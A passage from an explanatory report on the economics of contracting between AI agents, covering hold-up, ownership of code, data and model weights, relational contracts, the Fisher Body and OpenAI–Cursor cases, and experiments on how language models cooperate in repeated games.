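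Agents also cannot rely on clear drafting to avoid disputes. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) examined disputed bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade on future events. Language models with access to public information usually reached the same decisions as the market's own voting system. But they could not predict from a bet's wording whether it would be disputed, because disputes usually came from late or conflicting evidence.

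The judge may also be dishonest. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, warns that escrow with an evaluator replaces trust in the partner with trust in the evaluator. A provider could bribe the evaluator or secretly control it. The two sides can reduce this risk by choosing the evaluator together before the work starts and allowing an appeal. *Judge AI* (2026) suggests using AI for low-stakes disputes that can be settled by applying rules mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results. A dispute over a missed monthly delivery fits that description better than one over whether a pipeline is good enough to justify its first instalment.

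Even an honest judge has little to enforce when the contract doesn't cover the dispute. If the retailer changes its order format in the second year and the contract has no terms for such changes, the outcome may depend on who has the right to modify the pipeline.

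## Deciding who should own what is built

When a contract doesn't cover a dispute, the owner of the disputed asset usually decides. If the retailer changes its order format in the pipeline's second year, a builder that owns the code can charge a new fee for adapting it, whereas a retailer that owns the code can give the job to another agent.

Grossman and Hart built a theory of ownership on this power, residual control, in 1986, and Hart and John Moore extended it in 1990. An owner can keep using the asset if bargaining fails, so it has a better fallback. It therefore keeps more of the value its work creates and has more reason to invest. The other side has a worse fallback and less reason to invest. In simple cases, the side whose investment matters more should own the asset.

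### How ownership affects investment

Suppose a builder spends *i* on a pipeline, and the user spends *j* on cleaning up its records and reorganising its work around the pipeline. The builder's spending creates a value of 8√*i* and the user's creates 4√*j*, in thousands of dollars. If they stop working together, the owner of the pipeline can still get elsewhere half the value that its own spending created, while the other side gets nothing.

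If the builder owns the pipeline, its profit under Nash bargaining is

4√*i* + ½(8√*i* + 4√*j* − 4√*i*) − *i* = 6√*i* + 2√*j* − *i*.

The builder keeps three quarters of the value it creates, so it spends 9. The user keeps half of the value it creates and spends 1. The joint surplus is (24 − 9) + (4 − 1) = 18. The table compares this with other arrangements.

| Who controls the pipeline | Builder spends | User spends | Builder's profit | User's profit | Joint surplus |
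|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 9 | 1 | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| User | 4 | 2.25 | 5.5 | 10.25 | 15.75 |
| Both, and each can veto its use | 4 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Each has its own copy | 9 | 2.25 | 10.5 | 8.25 | 18.75 |
| Best possible spending | 16 | 4 | | | 20 |

The builder would gain 5.5 from ownership and the user 3.25. If the user starts with the rights, the builder can buy them at any price between those two figures and leave both better off. They should settle ownership before either side invests, since it affects only later spending.

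Giving each side a veto leads to the lowest surplus in the table, though it may sound fair. Neither side can use the pipeline alone, so neither has a fallback and each keeps only half of the value it creates.

If each side instead keeps a working copy, both have a fallback and the surplus rises to 18.75. This assumes that a user that leaves takes only the value of its own spending, but code often includes the builder's work too. If the user's copy also preserved half of the value the builder had created, the builder would again keep only half of that value, and the surplus would fall to 15.75.

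The builder does even worse if the user has the only copy. It then keeps a quarter of the value it creates and spends 1, so the surplus falls to 10.75. A builder whose knowledge is all in the code therefore has good reason to license the pipeline and keep the right to modify it. If the builder's staff or agents must keep improving the pipeline, it can hand over the code more safely, because the user still needs them.

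### What there is to own

An integration usually combines several assets, and owning one of them may not give much control over the others.

| Asset | What its owner can decide |
|---|---|
| Code | Who may copy, change or resell the connector |
| Data | Who may use the records, and for what purposes |
| Credentials (keys and logins) | Which agents may enter a system, and for how long |
| Endpoints (addresses where a program accepts requests) | Which requests the system accepts, in what format and at what price |
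| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Who may run, retrain or withdraw the model |

Contracts often cover code in more detail than new uses of data. A builder might want to use the retailer's order records to train an agent that it can sell to other shops. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the right to decide on such unforeseen uses as residual control. A firm that holds both the data and this right may exploit people's information in ways they never expected. Giving the right to individuals instead means that firms must ask for consent so often that people tire of the requests or refuse by default. For the pipeline, the retailer could keep the right to approve new uses and give the builder a narrow licence to use the data for testing and repairs.

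The partner can apply pressure quickly through credentials and endpoints. A retailer can revoke a key in minutes, and the connector will then stop working even if the builder owns all of its code. Zhang and Xu (2026) argue in *Delegation Rights* that the right to send an agent into an account can also be separate from ownership of the platform.

Who owns a model's weights matters even to a firm that builds its own software. Klotz describes AI-assisted development as a hybrid, because the firm owns the code but depends on outside AI infrastructure. An agent's instructions may work well only with one model, so the model's owner can make those instructions less valuable by withdrawing the model.

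Splitting these assets between the two sides can recreate the double veto. Suppose the builder owns a connector that works only with the retailer's endpoint, and the retailer has no other connector. Each asset is then useless without the other. Hart and Moore concluded that such assets should have a single owner. If that is impractical, the contract can guarantee the builder access to the endpoint for a fixed period, which at least stops the retailer from threatening to cut it off until the period ends.

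Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless*, apply the theory to specialised AI firms that sell through an orchestrator, a general-purpose agent that receives a request and chooses which tools to call. The contract may promise the specialist a fixed share of revenue, but the orchestrator's owner controls how many requests the specialist receives. A specialist that earns 70% of each sale still loses half its income if the orchestrator sends half of the specialist's customers elsewhere.

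Hydari and Muzaffar therefore advise specialists to keep control of assets that are useful with any orchestrator, such as audit records, review procedures and their own customer relationships. They support this advice with theory and examples, but don't measure how much specialists invest. But as the table shows, the more the specialist controls, the less reason the orchestrator's owner has to invest in their joint product.

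### General Motors and Fisher Body

A more drastic solution is vertical integration, which brings both sides of a supply relationship under one owner. The standard example is General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body, its supplier of car bodies.

In 1919, General Motors agreed to buy almost all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years. It also bought 60% of Fisher's shares, although a voting trust limited its control for the first five years. The exclusive contract protected Fisher's investment in specialised capacity. To protect General Motors, the contract set the price at Fisher's cost plus 17.6%, with limits based on what other customers paid.

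Klein and colleagues wrote in 1978 that this contract enabled Fisher to hold up General Motors. Demand for closed cars grew much faster than expected, and the fixed margin became very profitable for Fisher. Klein and colleagues wrote that Fisher also refused to put its plants next to General Motors' assembly lines. General Motors bought the remaining Fisher shares in 1926.

The price formula could also discourage efficient investment, because its definition of cost left out interest on capital. Suppose a body costs $100 to make, and new equipment would cut this to $70 at a financing cost of $20 per body, for an overall saving of $10. Fisher earns 17.6% of the production cost, so the equipment would reduce its earnings from $17.60 to $12.32 per body. Fisher would also have to pay the $20 itself, leaving it with a loss of $7.68. A contract that pays an agent's model fees plus a percentage gives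 the agent's principal a similar reason to avoid tools that would reduce those fees.

Coase disputed the story in 2000. He argued that Fisher had built plants close to General Motors, and that General Motors wanted the merger to bring the Fisher brothers and their expertise fully into the company. He also pointed to A. O. Smith, an independent firm that used highly specialised equipment to make car frames for General Motors. The two companies did business for decades without merging.

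Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber also rejected the hold-up account that year. The sociologist Robert Freeland went further and argued that the merger had made General Motors more vulnerable, because the company now depended on the brothers as executives. Benjamin Klein replied that the hold-up was real, and in later accounts he put more weight on a dispute over a new plant in Flint to serve General Motors' Buick division.

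Because the basic facts are so disputed, the case is weak evidence that integration solves hold-up. It is more useful as a warning that an exclusive contract protecting one side's investment can give that side power over the other when demand changes, whether or not Fisher used that power.

### OpenAI and Cursor

In 2026, a change of ownership put a supply relationship in the AI industry at risk. Cursor, a coding tool, offers programmers models from several companies, including OpenAI. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX already owned xAI, which makes the rival Grok models.

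Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the final date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gave distrust as the reason, alleging that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought the company and citing Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, but said Cursor would not receive its future models.

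Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell objected that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", as The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026) reported. The two sides kept talking, and OpenAI extended access when the November date arrived. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement under which Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and get the newer ones, including Astra. The agreement has stronger protections governing how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to the Reuters report in Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

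Parts of this story resemble hold-up. Cursor had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years and had built features around its models. After Cursor had made that investment, OpenAI threatened to leave and got better terms.

But OpenAI's August statement announced an exit and did not ask for a higher price or any other concession. Cursor also had alternatives. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor*, reported that Cursor already offered models from Anthropic, Google and xAI, and that Anthropic said it would add computing power to support its Claude models there. Programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models with their own keys, but some of Cursor's most convenient features needed access that ran through Cursor itself, according to Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*.

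One way to tell hold-up from a refusal to supply is to ask what OpenAI would have done if Cursor had invested nothing in OpenAI's models. OpenAI would still have had a reason to keep its technology from a competitor it didn't trust, so the announcement is better described as a refusal to supply a rival's subsidiary. Cursor's dependence may still have strengthened OpenAI's position in the talks that followed, and the undisclosed terms could include a higher price.

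OpenAI also had an investment to protect. Outsiders can't easily verify whether a customer is using a model's outputs to train a competing model, so a right to cancel gave OpenAI some protection that didn't depend on proving a breach in court.

Cursor owned its code, but this gave it no control over OpenAI's weights or endpoints, and the contract gave it only eleven weeks to adjust. A builder can ask for longer notice, or for compensation if a new owner cancels. The retailer's pipeline cost $30,000 to build, and $14,000 of that is reusable, so a $16,000 fee would cover the builder's loss if the retailer's new owner cancelled after the builder finished the work but before any payment.

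### When one firm runs both agents

Common ownership removes the conflict over price only if the firm tells its agents to maximise the whole firm's profit. Suppose one company runs both the seller's agent and the buyer's agent in the adaptation example. The price between them only moves money between the company's accounts, while adapting the unit raises the company's total profit from 10 to 14. Agents instructed to maximise that total will adapt the unit.

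But if the company tells each agent to maximise its own division's profit, the agents face the original game again, and the company loses the same 4 that two separate firms would lose.

The company can at least fix this, because it controls both agents' instructions. In Grossman and Hart's theory, integration always has a drawback, because a manager who loses ownership invests less. A company that runs both agents can instead set their budgets at the best levels. In the square-root example, it would spend 16 on the builder's side and 4 on the user's and obtain the full surplus of 20, which is more than independent firms could achieve under any division of ownership.

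How close a real company can get depends on how well it controls its agents. Hadfield and Koh suggest that developers could design agents that don't dislike work as humans do, which would make much monitoring unnecessary. They also note that developers typically train agents on narrow goals, such as the number of customers served. There is little direct evidence on hold-up inside a firm, since Yao and colleagues had each agent act for a different principal. A company could run the same games with one principal and compare how agents behave when told to pursue their division's profit and when told to pursue total profit.

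People may still be able to hold up the company. If only one engineer understands how the two agents work together, that engineer can demand a raise once the company depends on the system. Freeland made a similar argument about the Fisher brothers.

Integration can also leave a firm dependent on outside suppliers. SpaceX brought Cursor and Grok under one owner, but its customers still wanted OpenAI's models, and the purchase led OpenAI to threaten to withdraw them. Before merging to avoid hold-up, a firm should check whether the merger will upset a supplier it cannot replace.

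Buying the other company to secure a single pipeline would cost far more than hold-up could. The retailer can integrate more cheaply by running its own agent and having it build the pipeline. It then keeps the full return on the work but gives up whatever the outside builder had learned from other customers.

### Whether agents will make firms smaller or larger

Coase argued that firms exist because some work costs more to buy on the market than to do internally. AI agents could reduce both the cost of buying and the cost of managing work internally, so their effect on firm size is uncertain.

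In *Will AI Kill the Firm*, Mahroum (2025) argues that agents can now write reliable agreements for smart contracts to enforce. Williamson argued that firms exist partly because people cannot foresee every contingency and may behave opportunistically, especially after specialised investments. If AI solved these problems, firms would have less reason to own their suppliers. But better drafting and automatic enforcement do little to protect the investments most exposed to hold-up, because no test can measure their quality.

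In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) make a more limited case for smaller firms. When every software component must link directly to every other, the number of links grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Twenty components need 190 links, but only 20 if each connects once to a shared protocol. Agents can also write and repair these connections, so a company can buy small, specialised services instead of maintaining everything itself. The advantage is greatest in fields where knowledge changes quickly, because a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up across many clients.

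The prediction depends on the cost of checking the results. If a task that uses ten services costs ten times as much to verify as a task that uses one, the savings on connections may disappear. Klein and Wieczorek also expect work to become centralised again if a protocol's owner uses it to control access or if one party has to accept all the liability. They accept that highly specific investments, such as those in a company's central records, still favour integration as protection against hold-up. Both run a company that builds infrastructure for this market, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

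The opposing argument is that agents remove the limits on how large a company can grow. Hadfield and Koh point out that people can communicate only so much and their knowledge is hard to pass on, while a firm can copy what one agent has learned to all the others. More work also produces more data for improving the agents, which favours firms that are already large. They cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling organisational costs cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few that operate across many industries.

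Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) reach a similar conclusion from property-rights theory in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. A local manager often knows things that headquarters doesn't, and has bargaining power because nobody can take that knowledge away. Goldfarb's *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* summarises their argument that AI can make this knowledge transferable and let headquarters process far more of it. Decisions then move to the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less local autonomy. They find early evidence largely consistent with this, but also identify conditions that favour decentralisation.

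The same change can affect a builder, whose staff may once have kept their knowledge of a retailer's exceptions in their heads. When an agent's instructions contain that knowledge, the retailer can ask to own it, and a builder that agrees loses part of its fallback. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation can weaken people's incentives to invest in their own skills. A builder would likewise have less reason to refine instructions that the retailer could take to a cheaper competitor.

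These forecasts may hold for different kinds of work. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) expect a capability such as extracting figures from invoices to become a separate service when customers can check its output cheaply and transfer responsibility for it. They expect one organisation to keep control of producing an audit opinion, because someone has to gather evidence, review it and answer for the result.

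Hold-up is a further reason for a firm to separate the two kinds of work. The retailer can safely buy scheduling and a database connector from outside vendors, since many can supply them and a test can show whether they work. It has more reason to own the approval rules and build them with its own agent, because their quality is hard to prove and they are worth little to anyone else.

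## Relying on a continuing relationship

A builder that can neither prove the quality of its work nor own the result can still stop working for a partner that doesn't pay. If the partner values the future work enough, it will pay even though no court can force it to. Economists call this kind of arrangement a relational contract.

### When a promise to pay enforces itself

Suppose the buyer and seller in the adaptation example meet repeatedly. In each round, the seller spends 8 adapting a new unit, and the buyer then voluntarily pays a price *P*. If either fails to do its part, they return permanently to the outcome without promises, in which the seller leaves each unit plain and the buyer pays almost nothing for it.

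The buyer's choice depends on its discount factor δ, the weight from 0 to 1 that it gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff of 1 in every round, starting now, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

A buyer that keeps its promise earns 22 − *P* in every round, which is worth (22 − *P*)/(1 − δ). A buyer that defaults gets this round's adapted unit almost free and earns 22. It then earns 10 on a plain unit in every later round, so defaulting is worth 22 + 10δ/(1 − δ). The buyer therefore keeps paying if

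(22 − *P*)/(1 − δ) ≥ 22 + 10δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 22 − *P* ≥ 22 − 12δ, or

*P* ≤ 12δ.

The same limit follows from comparing a default today with a default one round later. If the buyer pays *P* today, it gets another adapted unit next round, which is worth 12 more to it than a plain one. The buyer will therefore pay if *P* is no more than 12 discounted by one round.

The seller earns *P* − 8 by adapting and about nothing by leaving the unit plain, so it needs a price of at least 8. A price can satisfy both sides only if 8 ≤ 12δ, which means that δ must be at least 2/3. With δ = 0.9, for example, any price from 8 to 10.8 works. (If the price after a default is 1, as in the one-off game, both limits on *P* rise by 1 and δ must still be at least 2/3.)

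Meeting this condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each side expects the other to cheat from the start, the seller never adapts, and neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone. Before the first round, the parties should therefore agree on the price and what counts as a default, even if no court will enforce either.

### The chance that one side leaves

Impatience alone is unlikely to break such an arrangement if the rounds are short. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a payment due in a month is worth about 99% of the same payment today. A greater danger is that one side leaves, because its principal closes, is sold or no longer needs the work.

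If this happens with probability *q* after each round, the next round takes place with probability 1 − *q*, so δ(1 − *q*) replaces δ in the calculation. The arrangement then needs δ(1 − *q*) ≥ 2/3. With δ = 0.99, *q* must be below about 0.33.

| Chance of leaving after each round (*q*) | Weight on the next round | Highest price the buyer will pay | Seller's profit at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
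| 0 | 0.99 | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 10.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.59 | 7.1 | None, since the price is below cost |

A relationship with a one-in-three chance of ending after each round lasts three rounds on average. For a builder that adapts its product once a year, this would mean needing to expect about three years of business. The risk of the relationship ending rises when a partner is about to change owners, as Cursor's customers and suppliers found in 2026.

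The seller may not know how well the buyer could do elsewhere. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012), by the economist Marina Halac, studies this kind of private information. If the informed party also has the bargaining power, it wants to understate its alternatives so that its promises look credible, and then break them. Suppose the buyer could earn 14 a round from another supplier but claims that it would earn only 10. The most it can credibly promise to pay is really 8δ, which is always below the seller's cost of 8. A seller that believes the claim adapts the unit and doesn't get paid.

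### What happens after a default

Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, found that the best relational contract can often use the same terms in every round. When a partner can see the result of the work but not the effort behind it, the parties do best to pay the full bonus for any good enough result and no bonus otherwise, because the value of future business limits how large a bonus anyone can credibly promise. For a connector, this favours one clear standard over a sliding scale of quality scores.

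After a default, both sides would gain from starting again, so a buyer that expects a quick reconciliation has little to fear from a threat to stop cooperating forever. Itoh and Morita (2011) note in *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Threat-Point Effect* that a result of Levin's addresses this problem. The parties can keep cooperating after a default, but on terms that leave the defaulter no better off than if cooperation had ended.

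In the adaptation example, a buyer that has defaulted could be required to pay 12 in advance for each later unit. It then earns 22 − 12 = 10, the same as without cooperation. The seller could now take the 12 and leave the unit plain. It would save 8 once but lose a profit of 4 in every later round, so it adapts the unit if 4δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 8. This again requires δ to be at least 2/3.

Changing who pays first therefore does not change how much patience the arrangement needs. In general, the parties' combined temptation to default must not exceed δ/(1 − δ) times their joint gain from each round of cooperation. Here the temptation is 8 and the gain is 14 − 10 = 4.

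A better fallback makes cooperation harder to sustain, because a party that defaults then loses less. If the buyer could earn 12 a round after falling out with the seller, the joint gain would drop from 4 to 2 and δ would have to be at least 0.8. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) show in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* that, for this reason, the mere availability of a mediocre market can prevent a more efficient relational contract.

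### Ownership and the temptation to default

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy also show that ownership affects how tempting it is to default. In their model, a supplier makes a good that its partner can use and that also has value elsewhere. If the partner owns the good, it can keep the good without paying the promised bonus, so defaulting saves it the whole bonus. If the supplier owns the good, a partner that defaults still has to buy the good at a negotiated price, so it saves only the difference between the bonus and that price.

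Suppose good work raises a connector's value to the partner by 12, and the partner promises a bonus of 12 for it. The connector's value elsewhere can be high or low, a difference of 4. If the partner owns the connector, the combined temptation to default is 12. If the builder owns it and the parties would otherwise split the gain from trade equally, the combined temptation is (12 + 4)/2 = 8, so less future business is enough to support the promise.

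The result reverses when the outside value varies more. If the high and low values differ by 20, the combined temptation under the builder's ownership rises to 16. The builder is tempted to sell elsewhere when the outside value is high, and the partner is tempted to demand a discount when it is low. Neither temptation arises under the partner's ownership.

For a builder whose work has a small and fairly steady outside value, this is an argument for running the connector on its own servers instead of handing over a copy. But Baker and colleagues also warn that a builder that owns the good has a reason to spend effort making it attractive to other users, purely to bargain for a higher price.

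### Adding a formal contract

A written contract can support an informal promise even when the contract doesn't cover the investment itself. Itoh and Morita found that a fixed price can reduce how patient the parties need to be to keep such a promise, provided that adapting the product lowers its value to everyone else.

Suppose the seller can now sell a plain unit elsewhere for 10, but an adapted one for only 2, because another customer would have to pay to undo the changes. The buyer must promise 18 for an adapted unit, to cover the adaptation cost of 8 and the 10 the seller could have earned elsewhere. Once the seller has adapted the unit, the buyer can offer 2 instead and save 16. Cooperation still yields a joint gain of 4 a round, so δ must be at least 0.8 for cooperation to last.

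Now suppose they sign a contract with a fixed price of 10 and the buyer informally promises a bonus of 8 for an adapted unit. The buyer can withhold only the bonus, so its temptation falls to 8 and δ needs to be only 2/3.

| What the adapted unit would sell for elsewhere | Lowest δ with no written contract | Lowest δ with a fixed price of 10 and a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
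| 13 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

In the last row, the written contract does harm. Adapting the unit has raised its outside value, so without a contract a defaulting buyer would still have to pay 13. Under the fixed price, that buyer pays only 10, so the seller depends more on the bonus.

Itoh and Morita cite evidence from the Japanese car industry that firms can sustain specific investments without fixing prices in a contract. Suppliers design parts for one manufacturer and regularly renegotiate prices with it. Those that improve quality and cut costs get better assignments later. In one study they cite, about 31% of close suppliers' spending on equipment was useful only to one manufacturer. These suppliers invest again with each new car model, whereas an agent may build an integration only once.

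### A single investment at the start

Halac (2015), in *Investing in a Relationship*, studies a single investment that a firm makes before a long relationship begins. The investment pays a return in every later round, but only while the firm works with a particular partner. The partner then supplies effort, and the firm can promise a bonus for it. The firm risks hold-up because the partner may use its bargaining power to take the returns.

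The investment also makes a continuing relationship more valuable, so the firm has more to lose by breaking its promises. With δ = 0.8, δ/(1 − δ) is 4, so a joint gain of 2 a round can support a bonus of up to 8. If the investment raises the gain to 3, the firm can credibly promise up to 12 and get more effort from its partner. Halac found that relying on informal promises can therefore lead to more investment than an enforceable contract on performance would, and sometimes to a higher total surplus.

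A firm that will set the terms does better to let its partner see the returns, because a partner that can see how much the relationship is worth has more reason to trust the promised bonus. If the partner will set the terms, hiding the returns makes them harder for the partner to take. A retailer that has just built its own order system might therefore show its results to a supplier whose terms it can set, but keep them from a supplier that dictates its prices.

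### Building and paying in instalments

A builder with one large investment to make can also divide the work into stages and wait for payment after each. This creates future business within a single project. The builder risks only the cost of the current stage, and a partner that defaults loses the later stages. Itoh and Morita mention two models of gradual investment from 2004, one by Che and Sákovics and one by Pitchford and Snyder.

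Suppose the seller can divide the adaptation into stages, each 80% as large as the one before. Each stage is useful as soon as it is finished. In total, the stages cost 8, add 12 in value and earn the seller 9. The work is quick enough that discounting doesn't matter.

| Stage | Cost to seller | Value added for buyer | Payment due | Buyer's profit from all later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
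| 2 | 1.28 | 1.92 | 1.44 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 1.54 | 1.15 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

After every stage, the buyer would lose more by ending the project than it would save by withholding the payment, so it pays. If each stage is *g* times as large as the last, the buyer will pay at most 12*g* in total. The ratio *g* takes the place of the discount factor, and the seller again needs *g* to be at least 2/3.

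The arrangement depends on there always being another stage. If both sides know that the tenth is the last, the buyer has no reason to pay the final 0.24. The seller expects this and won't do the tenth stage, which leaves the buyer no reason to pay for the ninth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier stage, as it did to the monthly payments for the retailer's pipeline, so the seller never begins.

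A builder can avoid this by combining the project with open-ended maintenance, so that a partner that skips the last construction payment also loses the maintenance.

Instalments work less well when nothing is useful until everything is finished. The buyer has a strong reason to pay for the early stages, because otherwise it gets nothing. That reason disappears once the last stage is complete, because the buyer has the whole product and the seller has no further work to withhold. The seller should therefore try to deliver something usable early, such as a connector that handles one type of order before the rest.

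### Agents that are replaced, copied or run without memory

All of these calculations assume that the same two parties meet again and remember what happened. An AI agent may run for a single task and keep no record of it, and its principal may replace it with a newer model before the next round.

The principal usually outlasts its agents, so it can provide the continuity they lack. To do this, it has to keep a record of past dealings, give that record to each new agent and tell the agent to honour earlier promises. It also has to make future profit part of the agent's goal, because an agent told to maximise profit on the current order has a discount factor of zero, however long its principal expects to stay in business.

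The builder should threaten to stop dealing with the principal, not just with the agent that defaulted. Otherwise the principal can start a fresh copy of the agent and carry on. Copies also make a default more informative, because if one agent withholds payment, others running on the same model and instructions may well do the same.

Replacing a model is a risk even when the records survive, because the new model may treat them differently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports differences in cooperation across providers and model generations. Suppose there is a 10% chance after each round that the partner's principal leaves and a separate 10% chance that it installs an agent that ignores past promises. The arrangement then has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 chance of surviving each round, so *q* is 0.19. The promise can still hold, but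 the highest price falls from 10.7 to about 9.6. A mistaken record has a similar effect if the seller stops cooperating whenever the record wrongly shows a missing payment.

Experiments support the need for some memory, though more is not always better. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds. In each game, copies of the same model could gain jointly by cooperating but gain individually by cheating. The agents knew that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. Without a record of past rounds, they hardly cooperated in two of the games. Cooperation rose sharply for most models when they could see the last two rounds, but longer records reduced it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

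| Model and game | Cooperation with 2 rounds visible | Cooperation with 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, public goods game | 82.6% | 45.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 51.2% | 9.5% |

In the other 10 combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or above whatever the length of the record. Where cooperation fell, the agents referred less to the future and more to past behaviour and risk in their written reasoning. Replacing the real record with an equally long one full of cooperation reversed much of the decline, so the length of the text was not the only cause. Asking the agents for decisions without written reasoning often reduced the decline too.

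Training may have strengthened this tendency. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of seven small open models before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and satisfy users. Copies of each version played for 200 rounds. Showing them forty past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point before this training, 8 points after its first stage and 11 points after its second. In a game in which players could give up some of their own payoff to benefit the others, models shown forty rounds did so about 54% of the time before this training and about 10% after both stages.

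A principal could respond by giving its agent the last few rounds and a short list of unresolved defaults instead of the full history. It shouldn't leave the defaults out, because a partner that learned of this could stop paying without consequence. Before switching models, the principal can also give the old and new agents the same record and compare their decisions, as Liu, Du and colleagues did with different versions of a model.

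### How language models play repeated games

The agents in ContractSim only read that their game would be repeated, but agents in several other studies from 2025 and 2026 played the later rounds.

The broadest comparison is CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, which tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. It scored each result from 0, the payoff when everyone cheats, to 1, the payoff when everyone cooperates. The average was 0.07 in one-off games and 0.59 when the same agents met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round and the last three rounds visible. Repetition therefore achieved more than half of the possible gain without outside enforcement. With contracts that the agents designed and the game enforced, the average was 0.80.

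Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switched to the more profitable models, and the score under repetition rose to 0.99. This suggests that cooperative agents can survive competition if they can stop cooperating with agents that cheat.

Varying the chance of another round between 70% and 90% had little effect on cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. This is consistent with the theory, because with that game's payoffs, cooperation is sustainable whenever the chance is at least 50%, and all of the tested values were above that threshold.

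*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from different companies reacted in opposite ways in repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. Google's Gemini became less forgiving as the game became more likely to end. After being cheated, it returned to cooperation 3.4% of the time when the chance of ending was 10%, and 1.7% when it was 25%. At 75%, it always cheated. OpenAI's model became more forgiving when the chance rose from 10% to 25%, and at 75% it always cooperated. A builder that relies on future business to keep a partner honest is assuming that the partner's agent, like Gemini, cooperates more when the relationship is more likely to continue.

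Agents that don't know when a game will end can cooperate for a long time. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated in 89% to 95% of decisions through round 15. Nobody had told them that round 15 was the last, and theory would predict no cooperation if they had known.

*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) compared decisions in the final round of a repeated game with decisions in one-off games. Pairs of GPT-4o agents with cooperative personalities still cooperated fully in the final round. Pairs that included a selfish agent generally cooperated less than they did in a one-off game, so their shared history did not make the last payment safer.

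None of these experiments includes a sunk relationship-specific investment. The trust games come closest, because one player risks money that the other can keep. But in CoopEval's version, the two players choose at the same time, so the second cannot see the investment and then name a lower price. The results show that many agents cooperate when they expect to meet again, but they don't show whether a buyer will keep paying 9 for a unit it could get for almost nothing.

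A firm can test this by repeating the adaptation game with the agents it plans to use and telling them the chance of another round. If δ is close to 1, a buyer facing a 50% chance should pay at most about 6, so a seller should not adapt. At 90%, the limit rises to about 10.8, and cooperation is possible. Sellers that adapt only at 90% are responding to the value of the relationship. If sellers don't adapt at either probability, or if buyers default at both, the firm needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on future business with the same partner.

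## Relying on reputation

A seller's threat to stop working for a buyer does little to deter the buyer from cheating if the buyer seldom needs that seller again. But the buyer may still need other sellers, who can refuse to invest for it if they hear that it cheated another seller.

### What a default costs when other sellers hear of it

Suppose a buyer with a discount factor of 0.9 per round deals with ten sellers in turn, one per round, on the terms of the adaptation example. Each seller meets the buyer only every tenth round, so the buyer weights its next deal with the same seller by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. This is well below the 2/3 needed to sustain a promise between two parties. The buyer would pay at most 12 × 0.35 = 4.2 for an adapted unit, about half the cost of the adaptation.

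If all ten sellers immediately learn of any default and never again adapt a unit for that buyer, a default puts the next round at risk. The relevant factor is then 0.9, and the buyer will pay up to 10.8.

News may not always spread. At a price of 8, the buyer earns 14 a round on adapted units and would earn 10 on plain ones, so losing its reputation costs it 4 in every later round. That loss is worth 4 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 36 today, while a default saves 8. If the news reaches everyone with probability *p*, the buyer keeps its promise when 36*p* ≥ 8, so *p* must be at least about 0.22. (The cheated seller will refuse further work even if nobody else hears. Counting that loss too lowers the figure to about 0.17.)

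| Price | Saved by defaulting | Value today of a good reputation | Lowest chance of the news spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 36 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 9 | 27 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 18 | 0.56 |
| 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 1 |

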